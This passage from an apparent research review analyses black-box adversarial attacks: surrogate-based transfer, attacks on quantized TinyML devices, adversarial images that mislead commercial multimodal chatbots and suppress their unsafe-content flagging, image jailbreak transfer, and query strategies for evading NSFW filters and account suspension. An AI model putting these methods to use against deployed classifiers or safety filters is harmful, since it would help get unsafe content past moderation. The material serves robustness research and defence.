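At a budget of 0.4, adversarial examples made on surrogates of other designs fooled that network 43% to 66% of the time, compared with 76% for a surrogate of the same design. That gap is wide, although Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of design as limited, and the three surrogates without convolutional layers were among the four worst. The surrogate's accuracy mattered less. On traffic signs, examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from two surrogates with 71% accuracy, or better.

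Adversarial training stopped the attack only when the training perturbations were large enough. When a target trained on FGSM perturbations of 0.15 was attacked with perturbations of 0.3, FGSM on the target's own gradients succeeded 10% of the time and the surrogate's examples succeeded 39% of the time, a sign of gradient masking. A target trained on perturbations of 0.3 resisted both attacks, which succeeded about 1% of the time.

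### What each attack reads from an 8-bit network

A microcontroller in a doorbell or parking sensor may reveal even less than a cloud service. In *David and Goliath*, Miguel Costa and Sandro Pinto (2024) tested how well attacks work on the networks such devices run. They trained small networks at 32 bits, rounded them to 16 and 8 bits, and attacked each version directly. The table gives the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Square Attack changes random squares of the image and keeps each change that increases the error, as measured from the model's scores.

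| Attack | What it reads | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| ZOO | scores | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | scores | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| GeoDA | labels | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% |

ZOO cut accuracy by 63.6 points at 32 bits but did not reduce it at 8 bits, while the Boundary Attack cut it by about 81 points at both. ZOO compares two scores, and rounding often makes them equal, as in Bernhard's tests. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients in this way, 70% of the entries were zero at 32 bits and 88% at 8 bits.

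The Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient, but it also depends on small changes in the scores. The 8-bit network rounds its outputs as well, so a confident network can keep returning the same scores while the image moves toward the decision boundary. This probably explains why the attack failed. The Boundary Attack uses only the top label, which rounding seldom changes.

The 8-bit network was not much safer than the original. ZOO examples made on the 32-bit network reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 39.6%, and Square Attack examples reduced it to 29.9%. Harmful perturbations existed for the 8-bit network, but the score-based attacks couldn't find them using its rounded scores.

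The Boundary Attack needed larger changes at 8 bits, averaging 5.1 levels per color value instead of 0.7. Costa and Pinto conclude that decision boundaries are farther away at lower precision. But Carlini–Wagner examples from the 32-bit network changed color values by only 1.1 levels on average and left the 8-bit network with 5.6% accuracy, so the boundary was much closer than the Boundary Attack's results suggest. Since the network also rounds the image, the Boundary Attack's small final steps may have had no effect.

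Rounding the image may also explain some of the poor transfer that Costa and Pinto report. DeepFool's changes averaged 0.3 of a level, so rounding to whole levels would usually erase them, and the 8-bit network was still 78.4% accurate on the altered images. The 16-bit network rounds images much more finely but was still 46.1% accurate, so the examples were also fragile because DeepFool stops just past the original network's boundary.

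### Fifty thousand labels from a device

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates on the labels produced by an 8-bit network. Their attacker doesn't know the network's design or weights but has temporary access to the device. The attacker bypasses the camera to feed images directly to the chip, then infers each label from an output such as a pin that switches on when the network detects something.

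For CIFAR-10, the team collected labels for 50,000 images and used them to fine-tune two larger networks pretrained on ImageNet. These surrogates agreed with the 8-bit target on 82.7% and 83.8% of inputs. PGD examples made on a surrogate with a budget of 8/255 cut the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

It isn't clear how much the queries contributed, because the 50,000 images were CIFAR-10's whole training set, which comes with public labels. An attacker could train a surrogate on those labels without querying the device, and the study doesn't compare the two approaches. Papernot's experiment with trackpad digits is better evidence that an attack can work without the target's training data.

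Huckelberry's team also claims that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware. Their own results contradict this:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Points of accuracy lost, 8-bit | Points of accuracy lost, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on a trained surrogate | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| FGSM on a trained surrogate | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 5.2 | 82.2 |

The team notes that the surrogate attack worked almost equally well at 8 and 32 bits. The score-based attacks stop working at 8 bits and recover at 32, so the surrogate attack ranks above them at 8 bits and below them at 32. The team suggests that it falls behind at 32 bits because it still acts as if the target were quantized, but the surrogates were full-precision networks in both cases.

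Even the ranking is uncertain, because the team took the figures for ZOO and the Square Attack from Costa and Pinto, who trained their own networks and used different budgets. The L-infinity Square Attack changed color values by at most about 0.01, a third of the surrogate attack's budget.

### A two-class task

The second test used a network that decides whether a photograph contains a person. The surrogate attack cut its accuracy by only 10 to 13 percentage points at either precision. In Costa and Pinto's tests on this task, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA had no effect. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that these methods fail on two-class boundaries and that an attacker who sees only labels must use a surrogate.

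That explanation can't be right in general, because the Boundary Attack only checks whether the label is still wrong, and so treats every task as having two classes. Quantization isn't the cause either, because the attack also failed on the 32-bit network.

The size of the changes suggests that the attack hardly ran. On CIFAR-10 it altered an average of 3,070 of the 3,072 color values. On the person-detection task it altered 2,765 of 27,648 at 32 bits, as if it had changed nearly every value in one photograph in ten and none in the others. Part of the reason may be that Costa and Pinto started the attack from random noise, which the network may nearly always label "no person". The attack would then have no starting image for photographs with that label, though it could have started from a photograph of a person. This wouldn't explain the failures on photographs that do contain people, so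 the setup or the software may also have been at fault.

Huckelberry's team also argues that an image has to move farther to cross the boundary when there are only two classes. But DeepFool reduced the 32-bit person detector's accuracy to 7.5% with an average change of 0.2 levels, compared with 0.3 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A simpler explanation for the weak surrogate attack is that the surrogates were poor. They agreed with the 8-bit target on only 79% to 82% of inputs, where guessing would give about 50%, and their accuracy was only 70% to 72%.

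### Paying once or paying per image

The queries for training a surrogate are made only once, and each later attack takes just the query that submits the image. Other black-box attacks need new queries for every image. If such an attack takes $q$ queries per image and training the surrogate takes 50,000, the surrogate requires fewer queries in total when the attacker targets more than about $50{,}000/q$ images.

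On three microcontrollers, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 queries for the surrogate would take between 0.5 and 3.4 hours. Huckelberry and colleagues estimate 9.3 to 67.8 hours for the L-infinity Square Attack on 1,000 images, or about 1,000 queries per image. At that rate, the surrogate needs fewer queries than the Square Attack when there are more than 50 images to attack.

They also compare their method with label-only attacks that need thousands of queries per image, and call it orders of magnitude more efficient. Newer attacks reduce that advantage. ADBA took a median of 273 queries on an ImageNet network, which puts the break-even point at 183 images. DPAttack needed about 20 queries on commercial image-labeling services, which puts the break-even point at 2,500 images. The comparison is rough because these attacks had larger budgets and different targets.

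The surrogate attack lowered the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, so it fooled the network on about 55% of the images that the network had classified correctly. An attacker who needs one particular image to work is better off with a per-image search, which checks the result against the target. Huckelberry's team motivates the work with examples such as a sticker that hides a car from a parking detector. Such attacks need one physical pattern that works repeatedly, whereas the tests altered each of 1,000 digital images separately.

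### Proofs of transfer

Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024) were the first to prove, in *Model Mimic Attack*, that a distilled surrogate will eventually yield a transferable example. Like the later attack by Chistyakova and Pautov, their attack adds each failed example to the surrogate's training set and tries again, but it trains the surrogate on the target's confidence scores and keeps the search region fixed.

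In the proof, all the examples lie within a fixed distance of the original image, so an endless sequence of them must contain some that are arbitrarily close together. Eventually a new example falls very close to an old one, where the surrogate has already learned the target's scores. If the difference between the two models' scores can't change quickly, the models also agree on the new example, so it fools both.

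This requires three assumptions:

- The surrogate reproduces the target's scores almost exactly on every training point.
- The slope of the difference between the two models stays below a fixed limit in every round.
- The attacker can fool the surrogate in every round.

The proof also assumes that the surrogate's top label has a large enough lead on the final example. It guarantees a finite number of rounds but gives no upper bound, and the number could be enormous. The set of images within an L-infinity budget of a CIFAR-10 image has $2^{3072}$ corners, and any two of them differ by twice the budget in at least one color value.

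In practice, on CIFAR-10, the attack found its first adversarial example after 33 queries on average with a small convolutional network as the surrogate, and after 530 with a ResNet-18, counting only successful attacks. With five starting images and five examples per round, it found no adversarial example before reaching its limit on rounds. Lukyanov and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't extend to label-only access without significant changes.

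Chistyakova and Pautov made such changes in 2026 by shrinking the search region after each failure. Suppose the region's radius starts at $\delta$ and shrinks at least by a factor $t$ each round. The surrogate must give every training point the target's label, with a lead of more than $2\varepsilon$ over any other label, and its scores must change by at most $\gamma$ per unit of L-infinity distance. If the attacker can still fool the surrogate in every round, the attack succeeds within about

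$$\frac{\ln(\delta\gamma/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

rounds. By then, consecutive examples are less than $\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, too close for the surrogate to give them different labels. The new example fools the surrogate, so the surrogate must also give the previous one a wrong label. Since the surrogate matches the target on that earlier example, the target must have been wrong there too.

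The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker can always fool the surrogate. If the target gives the correct label everywhere in the search region, the attacker eventually can't fool the surrogate near the last failed example, and the assumption no longer holds. An attacker can check the assumption during the attack, but can't know beforehand that it will hold for a particular target.

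The limit is also far above the number of rounds in the experiments. Chistyakova and Pautov used $\delta = 0.125$ and $t = 0.99$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 100, the formula gives 481 rounds. Their ImageNet tests allowed 500 queries per image and used 300 of them for the first training set. The remaining 200 queries cover about 20 rounds of ten candidates each.

The attack still succeeded on all 100 test images against ResNet-50, using only labels and an average of 488 queries. The largest change to any color value averaged 39 levels, compared with 46 for GeoDA and 92 for the L-infinity version of HopSkipJumpAttack. This exceeds the stated search radius of 0.125, or 32 levels, possibly because the attack starts from randomly shifted copies of the image. Papernot's approach is more attractive for attacking many images because it trains its surrogate only once, while this method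 trains a new one for every image.

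## Images that carry over to commercial multimodal models

Papernot's attacker had to train a surrogate on the target's answers. An attacker targeting a commercial chatbot that reads images can often skip that step, because public image encoders already make good surrogates. These chatbots run on multimodal models, in which an image encoder typically turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a language model uses it to write the reply. Companies keep their encoders private, but open ones such as CLIP probably learned from similar collections of captioned pictures. A picture altered to mislead several open encoders may therefore mislead a private one.

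### Toward the embedding of another picture

Pictures with similar content have similar embeddings. An untargeted attack moves a picture's embedding away from its original value, and a targeted attack moves it toward the embedding of a second picture. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with a panda at (1, 0) and a dog at (0, 1). If a change too small to stop a person seeing a panda moves the picture's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the dog and 0.6 with the original panda. The language model then receives an embedding closer to the dog's.

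With $m$ open encoders $f_1, \dots, f_m$, the targeted version looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(f_j(T(x+\delta)),\; f_j(x_{\text{target}})\big),$$

where $T$ is a random crop of the altered picture, enlarged to full size. The objective contains no labels, which suits chatbots because they answer in free text.

Averaging over several encoders helps for the same reason as using an ensemble of classifiers. *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial on 20 pictures. The attacks misled the Bard chatbot on at most 5% of the pictures with one encoder, 10% to 15% with two and 20% with three.

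The crop is the main idea of M-Attack, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They found that matching the whole picture brought its embedding closest to the target's on the open encoders but misled commercial models least often, another case of overfitting to the surrogate. When the crop changes at every step, the perturbation can't depend on one exact arrangement of the whole picture, so its parts have to carry recognizable features of the target. The crops also overlap, and changes build up where they do. A square crop with half the picture's area, for example, always includes the central 17%. Perturbations from earlier attacks were spread almost evenly, with little visible structure. Rotating or shifting the picture, which also cuts part of it off, worked fairly well in place of cropping, but varying its colors did not.

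### Bard and its rivals in 2023

Dong's team tested the untargeted version on Bard from September 10 to 15, 2023, after Google's update of July 13. They altered 100 photographs by up to 16/255 and asked Bard to describe each one. An attack succeeded only if Bard misidentified the main object; errors in color, number or background didn't count. Bard misidentified the main object in 22% of the pictures, for example describing a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face. It rejected another 5%.

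Dong and colleagues also attacked whole open multimodal models, including their language models, by making one chosen sentence more likely. They didn't try to make a correct description less likely because a picture has many, and the others would still be available. The resulting pictures misled Bard only 10% of the time. The team suggests that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do. However, the attacks' different goals may also have affected the result, since this attack aimed for a particular sentence and the one on image encoders aimed for any change of embedding.

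The same 100 pictures misled Microsoft's Bing Chat 26% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%. GPT-4V, which Dong's team tested on October 13, failed on 45%. The team calls Bard the most robust of the four, but with 100 pictures, the gap between its 22% and Bing Chat's 26% could easily be chance. Bing Chat also rejected 30% of the pictures because it detected noise, so it failed on about 37% of those it answered. GPT-4V rejected none. The team attributes GPT-4V's higher failure rate to vague descriptions of pictures that another service might have rejected.

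### M-Attack in 2025

Li's team used a harder test, in which the description had to resemble a second picture chosen in advance. It also covered 100 photographs with a budget of 16/255. The team measured success in two ways:

- **Similarity score:** the commercial model described both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model rated how similar the two descriptions were. A score above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, was a success.
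- **Keywords:** people listed keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o checked how many of them the description matched. The researchers reviewed a fifth of the results by hand.

| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
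| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The success rate above 90% in the paper's title is based on the similarity score. On GPT-4o, at least 13 of the 100 pictures passed that test even though the description matched less than a quarter of the keywords. A description of a child at a table would match one of the three keywords in the example but miss the cake. The attack clearly changed what the OpenAI models described, but their descriptions covered the full content of the target picture in at most a fifth of cases.

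The success rates also depend on the perturbation budget. With the similarity score, they were 82% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8/255, and 26% and 1% at 4/255.

The reasoning model o1 resisted adversarial images no better than GPT-4o did. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning happens only in text, after the image encoder has encoded the picture wrongly.

### Models of 2026

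Two later studies each introduced a successor to M-Attack and compared the two on newer models. The attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) matches several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last, and favors changes on which the encoders agree. The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) matches groups of small patches as well as whole pictures, and varies the brightness and color balance as it runs.

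Both studies used 1,000 image pairs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a similarity threshold of 0.5. Jia's team tested the last five models in the table in August 2026. The references in Nie's paper indicate that its "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1" were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Model | M-Attack, Nie's test | M-Attack, Jia's test | Nie's attack | Jia's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
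| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 21.9% | 77.2% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 28.5% | – | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 42.5% | 81.6% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 53.5% | – | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 31.2% | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 30.9% | – | 77.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | – | 85.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | – | 59.6% |
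| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | – | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 81.2% |

M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to between 22% and 29% on GPT-5.4. The drop doesn't prove that OpenAI's models became harder to fool, because the threshold for counting a success rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and the images changed. The rate on Claude models rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% on Sonnet 4.6, despite the stricter threshold.

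Newer model versions aren't reliably safer against the successor attacks either. Jia's attack did worse on the GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5, but slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on 3.5 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% for its own attack on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

Still, more reasoning does not reliably protect models. Nie's attack succeeded 64% of the time on GPT-5.5 without reasoning and 70% of the time with high reasoning effort, but this difference is too small to conclude that reasoning makes the model more vulnerable.

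These perturbations are larger than the usual term, "imperceptible", may suggest. Nie's typically changed a color value by about 11 levels. On six commercial models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% at a perturbation limit of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

These adversarial images also survive ordinary image processing fairly well. On 100 pairs and six models, Jia's attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without any defense and 80.3% after JPEG compression. Reducing the images to 4 bits per color channel lowered the rate only to 77.8%, even though this leaves levels 17 apart, slightly more than the largest change the attack is allowed to make. Rounding erases some of the changes and enlarges others, as it does inside a quantized network. The rate fell further, to 60.5%, with a filter that replaces each value with the median of its neighborhood.

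*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) contains examples from the companies' ordinary browser interfaces, which would include any processing they apply to uploads. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered image of a panda as a dog. The examples were selected, so they don't give a success rate.

### What counts as a success

Vague answers are mainly a problem for untargeted tests. When earlier attacks failed in Li's experiments, 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's were vague, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". An untargeted test may count such a description as a misread object, but a targeted test is less likely to count it as a success because it rarely resembles the target. In Jia's results, two weak attacks scored 0.5 or more on fewer than 1% of pictures for every commercial model, so few successes at that threshold come from coincidence.

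Answers that mix the original and target pictures are harder to judge. In one of Nie's examples, the original showed a toy fire engine and the target showed geese on water. Claude 4.6 described two geese in front of a red and yellow floating platform, while Gemini 3.1 described a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure. A judge may accept both answers because both mention a bird, but a user can tell from the second that something is wrong with the picture, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would count it as a failure.

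An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the similarity threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at a threshold of 0.9, where M-Attack succeeds on 0.3% of pictures on GPT-5.4. In Jia's test at 0.5 the rate was 21.9%, although the average similarity was nearly the same, at 0.268 and 0.255. The frequency-domain paper's own attack is stronger, but it reached only 3% to 15% at 0.9 on GPT, Claude and Gemini models. But 0.9 may be too strict, since two accurate descriptions of one picture can emphasize different details. Scoring pairs of descriptions of the same unaltered picture would show how high a realistic threshold can be.

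Question answering avoids this problem because the correct answers are known in advance. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about pictures, and their attack cut average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. This is good evidence that the models no longer recognized much of the original content, though it doesn't show that they recognized the target's content instead.

Results also depend on the choice of pictures. On the six models that Jia and colleagues tested with both samples, their attack averaged 85.5% on 100 pairs and 75.0% on 1,000. Two rival attacks also scored about 10 points higher on the smaller sample, so it was probably easier. One of those rivals, MPCAttack, scored 77% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Nie's test and 62% in Jia's, although both tests used 1,000 pairs. The two teams had drawn their target pictures separately, and small differences in scoring may also have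 contributed.

A company can change its model, image processing or filters without changing the product's name, so Dong's team recorded the dates of its Bard tests. If someone repeats such a test a year later and gets a different rate, the cause may be a change in the service rather than an error in the original result.

### When the aim is to change behavior

In all these tests, the model does its ordinary job but misinterprets the image. An attacker may instead want an image that overrides the model's trained behavior, such as its refusal of harmful requests. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models and found that such images worked on the models they were made for but usually had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model.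 The exceptions were models that were almost copies of one another. They don't claim that such transfer is impossible, and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) has since reported some transfer to two commercial models.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which distinguishes changes to a model's input from changes to its internal activations. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input but store information internally in different coordinates. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, but the same change to their activations may not. For example, if the first network's output weights are (1, 0), adding (0.1, 0) to its activations raises its output by 0.1. If the second network's coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees, the same addition leaves its output unchanged. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions,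 the average size of the effect on the second network is about 1.2% of that on the first.

Gupta and colleagues tested transfer between ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. Perturbations to the pixels transferred well, but perturbations to the internal layers mostly did not.

They argue that text is a multimodal model's real input, and that an image acts more like a change to the language model's internal activations. The meaning of those activations depends on the connector between the image encoder and the language model. This fits Schaeffer's result that adversarial images failed to transfer between models that started out identical but had their connectors trained differently.

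Misreadings transfer even though they pass through the same connector as images that override behavior, probably because they rely on a mapping that every multimodal model has learned. Each model turns its own encoder's embedding of a dog into the word "dog", so if altered pixels give a private encoder that embedding, the rest of the model supplies the word, however it represents the dog internally. Gupta's account predicts that changes to pixels will transfer, because pixels are the encoder's own input. An image that overrides behavior probably has to produce internal numbers that ordinary pictures don't, and there is no reason to expect another model to treat those numbers in the same way.

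Another possible reason, which Schaeffer's team offers, is that an image has so many adjustable values that an attack can nearly always find a solution specific to the models it was built on. This can't explain the whole difference, because misreading attacks transfer even when a budget of 16/255 lets them choose among up to 33 settings for each of 150,528 color values. None of these studies compares the two aims directly, using the same surrogates, targets and budget.

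Making a model misread an image can also change its decisions without overriding its training. Nie's team asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained particular kinds of unsafe content. The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures flagged from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Under attack, the models justified their answers by describing harmless scenes.

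## How realistic the decision-only attacker is

Brendel and colleagues argue that the decision-only attacker is realistic because companies can hide a model's weights and scores but not its answers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) also call this the most realistic kind of black-box attacker. Whether that is true of a given system depends on what the system hides and what each query costs the attacker.

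### What deployed systems hide and reveal

Weights are often less secret than this argument assumes. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an attacker who has the weights has no reason to use only the decisions. Many private models are fine-tuned or compressed versions of public ones, so the attacker may have a model closely related to the target. Attackers of such private models probably belong in the gray-box category of NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

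Customers have physical access to a model that ships on a device, but extracting it can be difficult. The attacker in *Breaking TinyML* has the device but can't necessarily read its firmware.

Some services also return scores. Clarifai returned them to Brendel's team and Amazon to Papernot's, although Chen, Carlini and Wagner cite Clarifai as a service that returns only a label. Both teams ignored the scores, but a real attacker would use them. Systems built to block bad content probably reveal less. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, say it is unclear whether any security-critical system would return scores.

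Some systems don't reveal a clear decision. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The result combines several layers and is delayed. A spammer whose post disappears an hour later can't tell which layer caught it, and so can't use bisection to find one model's decision boundary. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, which are not built for outsiders to query.

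Assuming a decision-only attacker therefore underestimates what someone attacking an open-weight model can do, and overestimates what someone attacking Facebook's spam filter can do. The assumption is most realistic where a single model quickly gives a visible answer, as in an image-labeling service, an upload filter or a doorbell that detects people.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

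A standard rule in security engineering is to design a system as if attackers knew everything about it except a secret key. Employees leave, files leak and devices get taken apart, and a defense that depends on none of this happening can fail suddenly. By this rule, a defender should test a model against attacks that use its weights, even if most attackers will never have them.

Black-box results only give an upper bound on robustness, so they can't replace that test. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to its nearest adversarial example. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance $d$, then $r(x) \le d$. If the attack finds nothing, $r(x)$ could still be tiny. For example, a defender who had tested Bernhard's 2-bit network only with ZOO would have thought it was robust.

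Apruzzese and colleagues answer that defenses which work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. The two positions concern different things, since a white-box test measures only the model, while a realistic black-box test also measures the effect of the limits, logs and penalties around it. For example, limiting each account to 100 queries a day doesn't change $r(x)$, but it may be enough to make an attacker give up.

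### From queries to hours

The Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries to converge on an ImageNet photograph. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second, like the one in *Breaking TinyML*, would take

$$\frac{1{,}200{,}000}{30 \times 3{,}600} \approx 11 \text{ hours}$$

to pass that many images to a model, provided that the model keeps up. The slowest board in that study would need about 82 hours. Either is feasible for someone who has stolen a device or simply bought one.

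The calculation assumes that the attacker bypasses the lens and sends exact pixel values. Pointing the camera at a screen would add noise far larger than the attack's tiny final steps.

Newer attacks take much less time. NIST says recent black-box methods need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take about half a minute at 30 frames a second. Querying through a social network is much slower. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that X, formerly Twitter, allows 2,400 posts a day per account. At that rate, 1,000 queries take ten hours and 1.2 million take 500 days.

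Account suspension is a bigger obstacle than the daily limit. Suppose the attacker wants to post an image that X's filter would block. In a typical decision-based attack, the filter would still block about half of the images the attacker submits. Salmani's team estimates that X suspends an account after 5 to 10 violations, so the attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts at most.

### Counting only the flagged queries

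Debenedetti and colleagues built their study around this problem. They call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in the class that the attacker wants to escape, such as "not safe for work" (NSFW). The attacker's total cost is then

$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}} ,$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of being caught. They ran earlier attacks on a ResNet-50, treating each photograph's correct label as the flagged class. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach an L2 distance of 10, or an L-infinity distance of 8/255.

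| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Opt-attack | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| L2 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJumpAttack | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

To reduce the number of flagged queries, the team borrowed from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with plenty of eggs can bisect, but someone with only one has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. A broken egg corresponds to a flagged query. Suppose the boundary could be at any of 10,000 positions on the line between an adversarial image and the original. Bisection takes about 14 queries, and on average half of them are flagged. Checking positions one by one from the adversarial end takes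 about 5,000 queries on average, but only the last one is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move in steps of 100 positions until a query is flagged, then check the last 100 positions one by one, which takes at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

This trick reduces the flagged queries needed to measure a distance, but not those that HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT use to estimate a direction. Each of their probes tests a random point near the boundary, and about half will land on the wrong side whatever the attacker does. Opt-attack measures a distance for every probe, so the trick makes it competitive again. With one-egg searches it needed 686 flagged queries, fewer than the standard HopSkipJumpAttack, although it had been the least efficient attack in the table. Sign-OPT uses only one query per probe, which saves queries overall but is a disadvantage when only flagged queries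 count.

The team's best L2 attack, a modified HopSkipJumpAttack, cut flagged queries on ImageNet by a factor of 1.56, from 953 to about 610, but increased unflagged queries by a factor of about 1,400, from 799 to 1.1 million. By these figures, the modification helps the attacker only if a flagged query is more than about 3,300 times as bad for them as an unflagged one.

Debenedetti's team estimates the real ratio at 1,000 to 10,000, based on the published policies of Facebook and X. The limits on X suggest the lower end. An account that can make 2,400 posts a day and survive 5 to 10 violations gets 240 to 480 posts per violation in one day, or roughly 1,000 over three days. At that ratio, the modified attack would cost more than the original. The team concludes that L2 attacks on real security systems may not be cost-effective.

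The L-infinity results are better for the attacker. On ImageNet, the modified RayS reduced the number of flagged queries needed from 244 to 103 but increased the number of unflagged ones from 84 to about 290. It is therefore the better choice for an attacker willing to make one and a half extra unflagged queries to avoid each flagged one. A version with the two-stage search needed fewer queries of both kinds.

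The team also tested RayS on a commercial NSFW detector, using 200 ImageNet images that another classifier had confidently labeled NSFW. The detector accepts only 8-bit images, so the attack could not make changes smaller than one level, and the perturbations were larger than in the other tests. Standard RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median perturbation of 32 levels, which is noticeable. The modified version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The service doesn't punish flagged queries, but on a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, as Facebook does, the team estimates that an attacker would need about 25 accounts per image with standard RayS and about 12 with the modified version.

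### When unflagged queries cost something too

Salmani and colleagues object that Debenedetti's designs treat unflagged queries as almost free. On X, 1.1 million unflagged posts would be about 470 times the daily limit. Their framework, published at ICLR 2026 as *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, lets the attacker set any ratio $c^\star$ between the cost of a flagged query and that of an unflagged one. The framework changes two parts of an existing attack.

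One change is to the search along a line. The new search tests a point $1/(c^\star + 1)$ of the way from the adversarial end of the remaining interval, whereas bisection tests the middle. If $c^\star$ is 9 and the boundary could be at any of 1,000 positions, the first query tests position 100. It has a 10% chance of being flagged, which counts as 9, and a 90% chance of not being flagged, which counts as 1, so each outcome contributes 0.9 to the expected total. At $c^\star = 1$ the method is ordinary bisection, and as $c^\star$ grows it approaches the one-egg walk. At $c^\star = 1{,}000$, the total for bisection is about 2.5 times that of the new search.

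The other change reduces the number of direction probes that are flagged, which Debenedetti's team had considered hard. HopSkipJumpAttack sends its probes from a point on the boundary, so about half are flagged. Salmani's version first moves the starting point a little farther from the original image, into the adversarial region, so fewer probes cross back over the boundary. Flagged answers are then rarer and more informative, so they get more weight. If 90% of the probes are unflagged, each flagged one counts nine times as much as an unflagged one, the same ratio as in HopSkipJumpAttack's baseline correction.

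The table gives median L2 distances on two ImageNet networks with $c^\star = 1{,}000$ and a total cost of 250,000. An attack with half its queries flagged reaches that total after only about 500 queries.

| Attack | Original | With unequal costs |
|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 16.1–17.5 | 6.4–7.6 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 22.5–23.7 | 10.7–12.3 |
| GeoDA | 9.8–10.8 | 4.4–5.8 |
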